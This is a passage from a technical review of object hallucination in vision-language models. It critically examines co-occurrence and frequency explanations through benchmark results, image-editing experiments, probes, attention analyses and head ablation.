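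Datta and Sundararaman measured how similar words are in meaning, on a scale where identical words score 1. In captions by five models, the average similarity between a hallucinated object and the closest of MSCOCO's three most frequent objects was 0.47 to 0.52, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the closest object in the picture. They conclude that the models strongly tend to hallucinate frequent training objects. The comparison favors this conclusion, because a hallucinated object can be identical to one of the three frequent objects, such as "person", and score 1, but it can never be identical to an object in the picture. The similarity to frequent objects fell when they left out hallucinations of those three.

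Datta and Sundararaman also show a limit of counting only objects in MSCOCO's 80 categories. In a check of 100 LLaVA captions, the usual word-matching program found only 59% of the objects mentioned, and they used a language model to find the rest. Hallucinated objects outside the 80 categories were less similar to the frequent MSCOCO objects and more similar to what was in the picture. Counts restricted to these categories may therefore exaggerate the influence of frequency.

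MSCOCO is also a small part of current models' training data, and counts over whole pre-training collections seem to be scarce. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) comes closest to such a count. It examines images that contain a dining table but lack objects that often accompany one in the pre-training data, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The unmodified model frequently reported the missing objects. Showing that the table prompted these errors would also require the error rate for images with neither a table nor the object in question.

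Li and colleagues suspect that models imitate false details in their training data. A test in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) bears on this suspicion. LLaVA-1.5 wrote new captions for images from its own training data. By the CHAIR measure, the training captions were nearly free of hallucinations, but the new captions contained many. At least for MSCOCO's categories, the model is not simply repeating errors from its training captions. It may have learned a prior from accurate captions, or it may recognize objects poorly.

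### What counting cannot show

The main difficulty, as with POPE's adversarial questions, is separating the effect of co-occurrence from that of frequency, because the most frequent objects also co-occur most often with other objects. In *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, the objects with the highest hallucination rates, starting with floor, wall and door, were also the most likely to be present given another object. But a room almost certainly has a floor whether or not it has a chair.

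Dividing the conditional probability by the object's overall frequency would correct for this. Suppose that people appear in 60% of photographs with a dining table and 55% of all photographs, while forks appear in 20% and 3%. By raw counts, people appear with tables more often than forks do. But people are only 1.1 times as common in photographs with a table as in all photographs, while forks are 6.7 times as common, so hallucinated forks, rather than hallucinated people, would point to a co-occurrence prior.

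An even simpler control is to keep the object the same. A researcher could take photographs without a fork and compare how often a model reports one when a table is present and when it is absent. The fork's overall frequency in the training data is then the same for both groups. Rohrbach and colleagues' remark about cats and laptops suggests a similar comparison, but they give no rates. The counts by Li and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues also lack this comparison.

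Models also mention common objects more often overall. Suppose a model mentions chairs 1,000 times and is wrong 100 times, and mentions toasters 10 times and is wrong once. Chairs account for 99% of these hallucinations, although the model is equally reliable about both. Testing whether frequency makes a model less reliable requires the share of each object's mentions that are false, which the hit ratio leaves out. Common objects are also missing from fewer images, so a model has fewer opportunities to hallucinate them, which biases the counts in the other direction.

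Missing annotations are a particular problem for companion objects, such as keyboards on desks, because an unlabelled companion is often present. Suppose that 80 of 100 desks have a keyboard and annotators overlook 5% of the keyboards. Of the 24 desks with no keyboard label, four actually have one. A perfect model would then appear to hallucinate a keyboard on 17% of these desks. If only one desk in 100 has a toaster, the same 5% miss rate produces almost no apparent toaster hallucinations.

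This may be why the corrected labels by Neuhaus and Hein slightly reduced false positives in POPE's adversarial setting. Labelling errors can account for many of a good model's apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides after one look at an image whether to answer or to inspect it further. Of 234 immediate answers that POPE counted as wrong, the corrected labels made 137 right and removed another 41 as ambiguous. The system answered immediately only when it judged the answer reliable, so the share of labelling errors among these 234 is probably unusually high. They may include missed objects as well as false ones.

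CHAIR uses two sources of labels because either one alone inflated the hallucination rate. Qiu and colleagues had people label everything visible in their images, including the background.

Even with perfect labels and a correction for frequency, a correlation between co-occurrence and hallucination would not rule out weak vision as an explanation. Many objects that often appear alongside others, such as forks and cups, are small and often partly hidden, so a model with poor vision would make more mistakes about them anyway. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) also criticises earlier work for showing only a statistical link between co-occurrence and hallucination.

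To separate the causes, an experiment in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) added enough noise to images to remove most of the visual information. Only 20% of the hallucinated objects persisted, and the paper attributes the other 80% to visual bias. In one example, the model reported a television while attending to a microwave with a similar glass panel and white frame. Just 8.6% of all the hallucinated objects survived both the noise and a method for suppressing the parts of the image behind a hallucination, and the paper attributes these mainly to the language prior.

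However, the 80% probably includes errors caused by co-occurrence. If a visible monitor leads a model to report a keyboard, noise that hides the monitor will remove the false keyboard too. The experiment separates hallucinations that depend on the image from those that do not, and a co-occurrence prior can produce both. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* attributes a larger role to language, because the hallucinations in and around words that the image hardly affected were often objects that commonly appear together. But objects that are actually in an image often appear in common pairs too, so this finding also needs a comparison with correct mentions.

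Edited images, such as those by Xu and colleagues, can separate the influence of commonly paired objects from poor visual recognition. A few common pairings dominated their original photographs, and the edits added many pairs of objects that had rarely or never appeared together.

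## Experiments that remove or replace objects in the image

An experimenter can test whether a monitor led a model to report a nonexistent keyboard by removing the monitor from the image and asking again. Most published tests instead remove the object itself. For example, an experimenter removes the keyboard from an image of a desk and checks whether the model still reports one. If it does, the remaining scene or some trace of the edit was enough to produce the false report, but the test does not show which part of the scene was responsible.

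### Photographs with and without the usual companion

*Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) describes SpurLens, a program that uses unedited photographs. It takes photographs that lack a given object and compares those that contain something that usually appears with it to those that don't. Because the missing object is the same in both groups, the comparison controls for the object's frequency, which the counts of hallucinated objects did not.

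For each object, GPT-4 proposes 32 items that often appear in pictures of it. Screening questions then exclude parts of the object and items that nearly always come with it. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object, scores every photograph for each proposed item. In the MSCOCO test, Hosseini and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring photographs and asked about the missing object in three wordings. They checked by hand that the detector had sorted the photographs correctly. They also dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls, which MSCOCO's annotators had often left unlabelled. For each remaining object, they report the item that made the largest difference, such as a bird feeder for birds with LLaVA-v1.6.

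The table gives percentages averaged over objects. The last two columns come from a parallel test on photographs that do contain the object.

| Model | False "yes" with companion | False "yes" without | Correct "yes" with companion | Correct "yes" without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.8 | 1.1 | 87.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.7 | 1.6 | 94.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 16.1 | 3.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
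| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 20.4 | 2.8 | 95.3 | 81.5 |

Models are more likely to answer "yes" when the companion is present, whether or not the object is there, as we would expect from a co-occurrence prior. The relative difference in false reports was even larger on 100 classes from ImageNet, another large image collection, where GPT-4o-mini's rates were 4.6% with the companion and 0.3% without it.

Choosing the largest of up to 32 differences exaggerates the effect. If a model hallucinated in 3% of photographs regardless of their content, and the 32 comparisons were independent, the largest difference would average about 5 percentage points by chance. LLaVA-v1.6's difference of 17.6 points is far above that, but GPT-4o-mini's 8.8 points is closer. Hosseini and colleagues found larger differences with SpurLens than with the best of several random rankings, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect,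 but it still contributes to the rates in the table.

The share of a model's hallucinations that a companion explains also depends on how common the companion is. With the rates in the table, a companion that appeared in 5% of the photographs without the object would account for about 28% of GPT-4o-mini's false reports, and one that appeared in 30% of those photographs would account for about 70%.

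SpurLens mainly compares photographs that contain a companion object with different photographs that don't, and the two groups differ in other ways too. A photograph of a bird feeder probably also shows a garden with leaves and small dark shapes that look like birds, and it is more likely to contain a real bird that the annotators missed. Some of the difference in hallucination rates may therefore come from visual confusion or missing labels. Editing the feeder out of the same photographs would test this.

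### Hiding the object

In a further test, Hosseini and colleagues used outlines of the objects to delete the patches that showed the object before the vision encoder processed them. On MSCOCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 33.6% of the images with the companion and 14.9% of those without. The rates were 34.1% and 14.9% for Llama-3.2, and 38.6% and 16.5% for LLaVA-v1.6.

Even without the companion, these rates are about five to nine times as high as in ordinary photographs. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models perform poorly on such unusual input. The rates may also be high because every picture originally contained the object, so the rest of the scene still suited it. Both groups of images have holes in them, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either rate. That difference is 19 to 22 points, which supports the idea that the companion, or something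 that comes with it, has an effect.

Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models about objects in completely black images. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 5.5% of the time and Llama-3.2 4.0%, while LLaVA-v1.6 never did. They attribute these answers to learned priors, but a general tendency to say "yes" seems a better explanation. A black image contains no object that could suggest another, and any particular object is absent from most photographs, so a model that followed its prior would answer "no".

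POPEv2, the benchmark in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, consists of 500 MSCOCO training images and a copy of each with a black patch over one object. Models answer the same question about both versions, for example "Is there a laptop in the image?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct "no", object covered | Correct "yes", object visible |
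|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0 | 94.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2 | 92.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8 | 94.4 |
| InternVL2-4B | 64.4 | 89.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.2 | 84.8 |
| InternVL2-26B | 65.2 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2 | 94.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave wrong answers for half of the covered objects, but some of these answers may not be hallucinations. In one example, a woman and a girl are looking at something behind a black rectangle, and three models answer that there is a laptop. People might well guess the same, and the original image does contain a laptop. The rectangle hides the evidence for a laptop without adding any against it, so the answer depends on the prior. The test therefore shows that models use the scene to guess at hidden objects, but not that they rely on it too much when the evidence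 is visible.

The patch's size and shape can also reveal the object. To control for this, one could ask about an unlikely object that would fit behind the same patch, or put a patch of the same shape over an empty part of a similar scene. The benchmark's main results include neither control. The paper also reports that models hallucinate more often on images from their training data, so a model may be remembering the laptop in that particular picture rather than expecting laptops on tables in general.

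In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) painted background over objects to avoid leaving visible patches. They removed one kind of object at a time from 500 of the MSCOCO photographs used in POPE, which gave 1,727 edited images. Human annotators then discarded or repaired images with leftover shadows or fragments, such as a tail that would reveal the removed cat. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" to 96.4% of the questions about the removed objects before the edit and 72.2% afterwards. For Shikra, whose training included object locations, the figure fell from 83.9% to 31.6%.

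LLaVA-1.5-13B's overall precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 34% of all questions about absent objects in this test. The model therefore falsely reported removed objects far more often than other absent objects. Yang and colleagues call such errors scene-conditioned hallucinations, because the remaining scene prompts them. Traces of the object that survived the repairs could also prompt them.

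Moon and colleagues also asked about objects they had left in the image. Depending on the model, 5% to 7% of these answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In one scene, removing a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers, while in another, removing a couch led it to make a mistake about a book. Co-occurrence may explain these changes, but the averages combine removals of commonly co-occurring objects with removals of unrelated ones.

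### Replacing the companion

Causal-HalBench, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the effect of a companion. It has 1,387 edited images made from 757 MSCOCO photographs, with edits like the earlier replacement of a monitor with a toaster. To choose the new object, Xu and colleagues took one of the monitor's companions in the picture, such as the keyboard, and listed objects that rarely appear with it. Google's Gemini model then picked one that would suit the space.

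They put the causal quantities described earlier into practice as three metrics:

- Contextual object accuracy change = accuracy on the keyboard before the edit − accuracy after it
- Absent object accuracy change = accuracy on absent companions of the monitor, such as a mouse, after the edit − accuracy before it
- Counterfactual object hallucination rate = 1 − accuracy on the toaster

Only the change in accuracy on absent objects measures hallucination, since the other two metrics measure omissions. The table shows the published accuracies converted to error rates, in percent.

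| Model | False "yes" on absent companions, before → after | Present companions missed, before → after | Inserted objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 → 14.6 | 9.0 → 14.4 | 7.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 → 20.5 | 11.1 → 13.9 | 29.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9 → 19.1 | 10.2 → 13.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 → 7.5 | 20.9 → 24.5 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9 → 17.8 | 9.1 → 13.6 | 6.8 |
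| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 → 1.9 | 30.0 → 31.8 | 27.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3 → 6.0 | 18.2 → 22.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6 → 12.3 | 18.1 → 26.2 | 21.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 → 5.0 | 17.2 → 20.8 | 14.4 |

The results of Xu and colleagues provide little support for their proposal that object hallucination "primarily stems from spurious correlations". Accuracy on absent companions rose by at most 1.5 points in six of the nine models, and some of those changes are small enough to be due to chance. It rose substantially in InternVL2.5 (7.1 points) and Kimi-VL (10.2 points). But even in Kimi-VL, false reports fell by only 41%, and in Gemini 1.5 Pro they fell by about 2%.

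The results do not refute the claim either, because the rest of the scene stays in place. A desk without its monitor may still have a chair, a lamp and a mug, all of which make a keyboard likely. Suppose the whole scene gives prior odds of 4 to 1 for a keyboard, and the scene without the monitor gives 3 to 1. If the visual evidence is 3 to 1 against a keyboard, replacing the monitor lowers the keyboard's probability from 57% to 50%. With even prior odds, the probability would be 25%. The experiment would show a co-occurrence effect of 7 points, when the scene as a whole contributes 32. Replacing several co-occurring objects one after another would show how much the rest of the scene matters.

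The companion effect could be smaller than it looks. All nine models answered "yes" less often about the edited images, both for absent companions and for those still in the picture. A companion effect would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to answer "no" about odd-looking images. Damage to neighbouring objects could also explain some of the misses. Having the same generator replace the monitor with another monitor would be a useful control.

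The inserted objects provide little evidence of a prior against unlikely objects. Six of the nine models missed them less often than they missed ordinary companions in the unedited photographs. This may be because the inserted objects were larger or clearer, since Gemini chose objects that suited the space. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations. However, it also missed 30.0% of the ordinary companions and had the fewest false reports of all nine models, so it seems less likely to answer "yes" in general.

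Xu and colleagues also had seven models write captions. LLaVA-NeXT's captions contained a hallucination for 38.8% of the edited images and, judging from the rate for all images, only about 11% of the originals. The researchers interpret this as a further effect of spurious correlations. But replacing a companion should lead to fewer mentions of other absent companions. The models may have named the object that the edit removed, or misnamed the one it added. CHAIR would count both as hallucinations, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

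### Changing the text and keeping the image

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, kept the image fixed and changed the text around the question. They generated 124 everyday scenes, each with an object unusual for the setting, and made a copy of each scene with an expected object removed. They asked about both objects neutrally, then with an added sentence that contradicts the image. For the unusual object, this sentence begins with "I suspect there is no", then "I believe there is no", and finally "I am certain there is no". For the removed object, the added text encourages a false "yes".

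As the wording became more certain, many of the openly available models denied more objects that were there, and several reported more that were not. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models changed less. Because the image was identical each time, the change must come from the text. Wang and colleagues summarise the results in a score called PriorRobust:

PriorRobust = 100 × [1 − (A + B) / 2]

Here A is the area under the curve of missed unusual objects across the four levels of certainty, and B is the corresponding area for false reports of removed objects. Each is a fraction of the largest possible area. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 21.8, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 61.6, Claude Opus 4.6 81.5, GPT-5.2 84.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5.

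When a user claims to be certain that there is no fork, the model may defer to that claim regardless of which objects usually appear with forks, so this prior is not a co-occurrence prior. A test of co-occurrence would mention the plate but not the fork. The areas also include errors at the neutral level, so a model with poor vision gets a low score even if the added sentences never change its answers.

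In a separate test, Wang and colleagues cropped the images around the unusual object, and most models then missed it less often. They conclude that many misses came from poor use of visual detail in cluttered scenes. But cropping also removes much of the scene that made the object unlikely, so the result is also consistent with a co-occurrence prior.

### Traces left by editing

Painting over an object is less conspicuous than covering it with a black patch, but the program that fills the gap was also trained on photographs and, as *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) points out, reconstructs the area according to its own prior. It might paint something like a keyboard in front of a monitor, and a model that then reports a keyboard would be partly right. The paper regenerated 1,306 edited scenes with a very different kind of program, and its main findings held. However,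 it studied which objects matter most to a description, so this only partly reassures us about tests of hallucination.

Xu and colleagues used CLIP to check whether their edits had removed the original object. The edited area's similarity to that object's name fell from 26.5 to 22.4. Before the edit, the same area scored 20.6 for the replacement object, which was not yet in the image, so little of the original object seems to have remained. Moon and colleagues found a fall from 53.7 to 47.9 in a similar check, but without a score for an unrelated object, it is hard to say whether that fall is large enough to show that the object was removed.

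Wang and colleagues measured how much each edit disturbed edges and lighting, and compared this with the number of false reports. The rank correlations for ten models ranged from −0.17 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. Visible traces of editing are therefore unlikely to explain the false reports in DO-Bench, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler inconsistencies might.

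A stronger control comes from research on whether models' explanations reflect how they reach their answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control edit meant to preserve an image's content instead of removing an object. This isolates the effect of processing the image. The paper also separates removed objects that are related to the question from those that are not. To study hallucination, an experimenter could compare removing the monitor with removing an equally large plant and with an edit that removes nothing. If the model reported a keyboard less often only when the monitor was removed, editing traces or a general shift towards "no" would not explain the drop.

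### Model size and newer models

Larger models do not consistently hallucinate less in these tests. In POPEv2, the share of covered objects that Qwen2-VL wrongly reported rose from 6% in the 2-billion-parameter version to 22% at 7 billion and 36% at 72 billion. Some of the first increase comes from the model answering "yes" more often in general, since the 7-billion version also recognised more visible objects. This does not explain the second increase, because the 72-billion version recognised slightly fewer visible objects than the 7-billion one. A larger model may be better at guessing what is behind a patch. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2, size made almost no difference.

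The larger versions of the models also did worse on BEAF, which removes objects without using patches. LLaVA-1.5 reported 61.4% of the removed objects as present at 7 billion parameters and 72.2% at 13 billion. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 51.9% and 84.7%. Image resolution may matter more than size. LLaVA-NeXT, which adapts its resolution to the image, answered correctly for 66% of POPEv2's covered objects, compared with about 50% for LLaVA-1.5. Better visual evidence should weaken the influence of a prior, but the two models also differ in other ways.

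On DO-Bench, newer models report removed objects much less often than LLaVA-1.5 does. By a rough calculation from the published totals, averaged over neutral and misleading wordings, LLaVA-1.5-7B falsely reported about 62% of the removed objects, compared with about 2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4% for GPT-5.2, 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 3 Flash. The mix of questions seems to differ slightly between models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also denied more than half of the objects that were there.

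Other tests from 2026 gave less favourable results. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of annotated photographs for pairs of objects that often occur in a particular relation, then erased one object from the pair in each of 1,595 images. Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026, answered 48.0% of questions about the erased objects correctly, compared with 64.5% for the older Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. Larger versions of a model usually did better on this test. For example, Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.0% with 7 billion parameters and 55.6% with 72 billion.

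But many of these questions are leading. One asks what the wheels under a skateboard are made of, with "There are no wheels" as the last of four options. Another asks whether there are wheels or chicken wings under it. Averaged over models, accuracy was 57.8% on direct questions and 31.6% on questions with absurd alternatives like these. The low scores therefore partly reflect the models' tendency to accept a question's premise. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model sort the errors by cause, and it assigned 95% to three types of co-occurrence. But the only other category was "unclassifiable", so the sorting could not have identified errors of vision.

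Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed essential parts of familiar objects, such as an aeroplane's engines, from 118 images. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original images, the models correctly identified the part as visible 93% to 98% of the time. On the edited images, the share of correct "not visible" answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with Kimi K2.5 at 58.5% and Qwen 3.5 Plus at 48.3%. In many of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the less confident answer, classifying the missing part as hard to see in 39.8% of cases and as clearly visible in 16.1%.

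More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2. It was right 65.3% of the time without reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, though with so few images the difference could be chance. Guo and colleagues selected the images by hand and present the test as a demonstration of the problem rather than a ranking of models. The test is also an extreme case, because nearly every aeroplane has engines, while many desks have no keyboard.

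These results show that models released in early 2026 still report objects that have been edited out of an image. None of the tests compares these models' false reports of an object with and without its usual companion in the image, so the strength of their co-occurrence prior remains unmeasured. There seem to be no published removal tests of models released since mid-2026.

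## Experiments inside the model: which component carries the prior

Edited photographs can show that a monitor makes a false report of a keyboard more likely, but not which component of the model causes the error. The vision encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for a desk with a keyboard and a desk without one, or the vectors may be accurate and the language model may add the keyboard. The remedy depends on which component is at fault, because retraining the language model cannot restore information the encoder never passed on.

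### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016 to study the layers of image classifiers, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). To test for keyboards, a researcher runs photographs with and without keyboards through the model and records the vector h that each one produces at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

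w · h + b

is positive for photographs with a keyboard and negative for the others. If the probe also classifies new photographs correctly, the vectors at that layer contain information about keyboards.

A probe can do well by chance when the vectors are long and the examples are few. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) checks for this by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because many probes average the vectors of all image patches, which can hide a small object.

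A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information either. In the earlier example of the dim desk, the scene gave odds of 4 to 1 for a keyboard and the visual evidence was 3 to 1 against it, which are +1.39 and −1.10 in log odds. Suppose that a vector inside the model holds these as two separate numbers. The model adds them, gets +0.29, which is a probability of 57%, and answers "yes". A probe that uses only the visual evidence gets −1.10 and answers "no". Only the probe is right, although both used the same vector and no component lost any information.

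The result also depends on the photographs used to train the probe. If monitors and keyboards usually appear together in those photographs, the probe will give weight to the monitor too, so it will have its own co-occurrence prior.

### Probes on images with covered objects

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* used probes to look for the cause of false answers on POPEv2, the benchmark that hides objects behind black patches. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on patched ones. At the sequence positions that hold the image, probe accuracy started at 100% and fell gradually to 94.9% in the last layer of the language model. At the positions that hold the question, accuracy rose after one layer and stayed higher in the deeper layers. The model's own answers were only 80.8% correct. The paper concludes that the bias lies mainly in the language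 modelling head, which fails to use accurate information.

A weakness of this comparison is that the 94.9% comes from the image positions, while the head predicts the first word of the answer from only the last layer's vector at the final text position. The probes on the question come closer, but they average over all its words. A probe on the final position alone would be a better test.

Even a gap at that position would not place the fault in the head. The head is itself a linear classifier, which prefers "yes" to "no" when

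(w_yes − w_no) · h > 0

The head uses the same weights for every object, whereas each probe has its own weights for one object. A vector may therefore encode that the keyboard is missing, but not in a form that the head turns into "no". In that case, the error comes as much from the earlier layers as from the head.

The paper also examines the scores that the head gives to possible caption words. For an image with a remote control, a bed and a person, the head gave higher scores to absent objects that often accompany a remote control, such as a television and a laptop, than to absent objects that rarely do. A co-occurrence prior would produce this pattern, but the association may already be in the vector from which the head calculates the scores.

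Retraining gives some support to the paper's view. The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B to stop producing its own false statements. Its F1 score on POPEv2 rose from 81.9% to 83.4% when they changed only the head, but fell to 80.4% when they changed the whole model. However, the model with the retrained head answered "yes" to 53% of the questions, down from 63%. A general shift towards "no" would help on this test even if the false answers originated outside the head.

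*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar test with animals that have an unusual number of legs. Probes on the vision encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model distinguished four legs from five with 95.3% accuracy, and probes on the last layer of the language model reached 89.1%. For abstract rectangles, the accuracies were 99.4% and 100%. The paper concludes that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge, which fits the fact that accuracy fell only for animals. However, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that differences in probe accuracy between layers do not measure how much information is lost. The model also counted the rectangles correctly only 65.5% of the time, although it had no memorised number for them, so a large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy can arise without any prior.

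### Comparisons with the encoder and with text-only answers

*NoLan* tests LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder without training a probe. The encoder comes from CLIP, which can measure how similar an image is to a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". The researchers took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, from the set whose absent objects are chosen at random, and used this similarity to decide whether each object was in the image. CLIP was right in 83.0% of these cases, with 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall. *NoLan* concludes that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

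But most of these cases are missed objects, not hallucinations. Going by the three percentages, LLaVA-1.5 missed an object in about 82 of every 100 wrong answers and falsely reported one in about 18. CLIP recognised about 80 of the 82 missed objects but correctly rejected only about 3 of the 18 absent ones. A program that always answered "present" would have scored 82%. The test shows that the encoder often registers objects that the model misses. For false reports, it suggests the opposite of *NoLan*'s conclusion, although a stricter similarity threshold might have rejected more of the absent objects.

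*NoLan* also compares the model's answers to a question with and without the image. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the wrong answers were closer to the text-only ones. *NoLan* bases its remedy on this finding and subtracts the text-only scores.

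Weak visual evidence would have the same effect. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% without the image. A clear picture of the object might raise this to 98% (a divergence of 0.81), and a blurred one to 55% (a divergence of 0.05). The blurred picture leaves the answer close to the text-only one because it adds little evidence, even if the prior is no stronger than it should be. The text-only answer also excludes anything that a visible monitor adds to the prior.

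### Shortcuts in the vision encoder

Hosseini and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL is largely responsible and the language model plays no significant part. They used 15 kinds of object from HardImageNet, a set of photographs ranked by how much of an object's usual surroundings they show. For each object, they trained a classifier to recognise it from the average of the encoder's vectors for a photograph. They tested each classifier on the 100 photographs of its object with the most of the usual surroundings and the 100 with the least. The classifiers recognised the objects more often in their usual surroundings, by about 6 percentage points on average. The gap for Qwen2-VL itself was 5.9 points.

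The 5.9-point gap is the largest of many differences, and the best of 16 random rankings gave a gap almost as large, 5.3 points. This does not undermine the comparison, because HardImageNet's original ranking, which involves no such selection, gave a gap of 5.8 points. A greater problem is that the classifiers were trained on photographs in which the objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, so they may have learned the shortcut themselves, even if the encoder represents object and surroundings separately. Their gap shrank when they had more training examples, which suggests that at least part of it comes from the classifiers.

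Two gaps of similar size can have different causes, so the evidence would be more convincing if the objects with the largest gaps in the classifiers also had the largest gaps in the full model. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the four models on these photographs. Hosseini and colleagues did not test the encoders of the other three, which had gaps of 12 to 14 points.

*SHIELD* (2025) also places the cause in the encoder. When LLaVA-1.5 received random noise instead of a photograph, it often reported cars, chairs and tables. The paper attributes this to the encoder's bias towards objects that dominate its training data. But the encoder's output passed through the language model, and a language model that expects common objects would give the same answers.

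*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives better evidence of a limit in the encoders. It applied linear probes to the encoders of six models. The probes were 86% to 91% accurate on images that had influenced Qwen3-VL's answers, and less accurate on matched images that had hardly influenced the answers. A more flexible classifier gained at most 2 points, so the probes were not limited by being linear. When a model seems to ignore an image, its encoder may have supplied little usable information.

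The results for the encoder and the language model are compatible. POPEv2 covers objects with black patches and measures false reports, while Hosseini and colleagues used unedited photographs and measured missed objects. An encoder can register that a large object is gone from a familiar photograph and still represent a small object poorly in a strange setting. The probes also differ in what they could learn from their training images.

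A co-occurrence prior depends on several components. The encoder has to register the monitor, a later layer has to connect monitors with keyboards, and the head has to turn the result into a word. *When Language Overwrites Vision* locates the fault at the interface between image and language, where training has pulled image vectors too close to text vectors. Which component does what may also vary. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted attention in three models built on CLIP so that the image vectors carried less context, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

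### Attention to the image

When a model writes a word, it gives each earlier position in its input a weight, called attention, which controls how much that position contributes to the word. Several researchers have found that models attend less to the image when they name hallucinated objects than when they name real ones, which would suggest that the hallucinated objects come from the language model. Zohrabi and colleagues tested this on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They found that, like an object's position in the caption (described earlier), repetition distorts the comparison. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it, and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones.

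The table shows how this works with invented numbers for words late in a caption.

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| First mentions | 50 words, attention 0.30 | 90 words, attention 0.30 |
| Later mentions | 50 words, attention 0.10 | 10 words, attention 0.10 |
| All late words | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Among words later in the caption, hallucinated objects appear to receive more attention than real ones (0.28 against 0.20), but only because more of them are first mentions. If words early in the caption are all first mentions with an attention of 0.50, and 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the hallucinated ones come early, the average over the whole caption is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44 for real objects and 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.32 for hallucinated ones. Real objects now appear to receive more attention, although the model gives both kinds the same attention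 when they match in position and in whether they are first mentions. This reversal between groups and total is called Simpson's paradox.

In the actual captions, the difference largely disappeared once Zohrabi and colleagues separated first mentions from later ones at each position. Low average attention is therefore poor evidence that a word came from the language model's prior. Individual parts of the attention mechanism may still be informative, and the detector Zohrabi and colleagues built uses them separately.

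### Switching off attention heads

Probes and attention weights show only correlations. Researchers can test whether a component causes an error by disabling it and seeing whether the error disappears. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues did this with attention heads, the units within each layer that calculate their own attention weights, in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They used images whose objects the model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than the image contained, for example four waterlilies when there were three.

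They disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with its average output, which removes information specific to the current input. They then ranked the heads by how often disabling each one changed the answer from the false number to the true one, and disabled the top three or top ten together. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Heads disabled | Repeats false number, before → after | Gives true number, before → after | POPE accuracy, before → after |
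|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 | 89.3 → 89.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 | 86.3 → 87.3 |

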